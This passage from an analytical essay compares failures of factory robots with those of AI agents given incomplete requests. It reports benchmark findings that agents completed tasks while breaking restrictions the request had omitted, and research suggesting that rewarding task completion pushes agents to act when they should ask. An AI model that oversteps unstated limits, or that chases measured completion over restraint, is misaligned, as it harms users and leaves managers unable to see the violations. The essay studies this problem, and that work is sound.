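An agent's wrong guess is also harder to notice than a robot's dropped bracket, which anyone can see on the floor. Huang and colleagues' agents finished 77.0 percent of tasks when the request was complete and 77.5 percent when it left out the restrictions. A manager who checked only whether the work was done would have seen no difference, even though the agents broke at least one of the missing restrictions in every task they finished without them.

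Both benchmarks used older or smaller models than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer models may guess less. But skill at well-specified tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment about vague ones. Of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, the two from OpenAI did best on complete requests and worst on incomplete ones. The ranking on incomplete requests was the same after adjustment for the questions the models had asked.

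The engineer's objection is therefore much stronger for restrictions than for goals. A model can recover a missing goal by asking about it, and developers can train it to ask more often. It is much less likely to ask about a rule that nothing indicates exists, so somebody still has to state that rule or block the action.

### Incentives, authority and haste

Verizon's technicians had the same rules and skills during their campaign as before it, and had only stopped being helpful. Much of the factory history may have a similar explanation, that the people who knew what was missing from the robots' tasks had no reason to mention it, no authority to correct it or no time. Noble traced the success of numerical control partly to managers' desire to control the shop floor. American carmakers' accounts made replacing workers with robots look profitable, and Tesla was in a hurry. At NUMMI, many of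 the people who had worked in one of GM's worst plants built cars far more efficiently under different managers. If this explanation is right, rewriting the robots' tasks would have achieved little.

Economic theory gives this some support. No contract covers everything, so somebody needs the authority to decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result in which two parties produce the most value together when this authority goes to the one whose decisions outside the contract matter more. This fits Kuhn's account of the machinists at Ford who wrote their own programs at a fifth of the usual cost.

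In another model, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, a subordinate makes less effort to learn about the job if the boss has both the authority and the knowledge to overrule him. But some punch-press operators taught themselves to edit tapes in secret, although they had no authority to change anything.

Incentives don't explain every failure either. Nobody at the television maker knew that warm frames were too big for the robot, so nobody was hiding it for gain. Haste doesn't explain Boeing's trouble well, because its managers had about two years before the robots arrived and still didn't learn that mechanics had been correcting for misplaced panels.

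The experiment by Huang and colleagues provides better evidence on this point than any factory. The models, harnesses and five-minute time limit stayed the same across versions of a task, so authority and haste did not vary. Success was zero when the request omitted the restrictions and 76.5 percent when it included them. The scoring accounts for part of that difference, since nobody can reliably obey a rule they haven't seen, but the better specification still had a large effect.

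Incentives still matter for agents, but they come from training. Factory workers may fear layoffs and hide spare seconds from their managers, whereas an agent learns from what its developers reward. Developers can measure finished tasks more easily than restraint, and Ji and colleagues think that rewarding completion encourages agents to act when they should ask.

Economists know this problem from schools. If a school pays a teacher according to test scores, she may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better in such cases, even if the school can measure test scores accurately. Similarly, developers might reward an agent less strongly for completing a task, or give it credit for asking a good question.

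Users have incentives too. Someone who approves 93 percent of requests is probably not reading all of them. A clearer task description won't make her slow down, but it may lead the agent to propose fewer wrong actions.

### The limits of the factory evidence

Most of the factory studies covered small groups of companies that researchers chose for traits such as fast growth or a cobot still in use. These studies can describe in detail the work people do around a robot, but they can't be used to estimate how common that work is.

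The famous cases have a different bias, because journalists and business schools prefer spectacular failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 new workcells fail. If reporters write about one failure in five and one success in a hundred, they will publish about 10 stories of each. A reader would conclude that about half of all workcells fail, when only 5 percent do. Factories install hundreds of thousands of robots a year, and hardly anyone writes about the ones that work. Companies that sell robots create the opposite bias by publicizing their best shifts.

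It is also hard to identify causes by studying only failures. GM's robots had incomplete specifications, but so did every robot that worked. To show that incomplete specifications caused the failures, researchers would have to compare similar projects that differed mainly in how well people had specified the task. Comparing Tesla's two assembly lines comes fairly close, but it tests the effect of the amount of automation, not the quality of the specification.

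The studies' age is a smaller problem than it may appear. Pfeiffer and the MIT team did their research before factories began trying robots with learned policies, so neither study can show how such robots would behave. Their findings about reprogramming costs may not last. But Boeing's managers did not know how their own mechanics positioned a panel, and buying a cleverer robot would not have changed that. The robot might have coped with the crooked panels, or, like the mechanics, it might have made corrections that nobody recorded.

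The research on agents also has gaps. Huang and colleagues removed information from their requests on purpose, so their results show what happens when information is missing, but not how often users leave it out. Ji and colleagues switched off all human approval, and they caution that their figures don't predict how often accidents would happen with people in control. Neither team compared the agents with people. A new employee who received the same incomplete requests would also guess sometimes, and unless we know how often, we can't tell whether the agents ask too rarely or the requests were too poor for anyone to follow.
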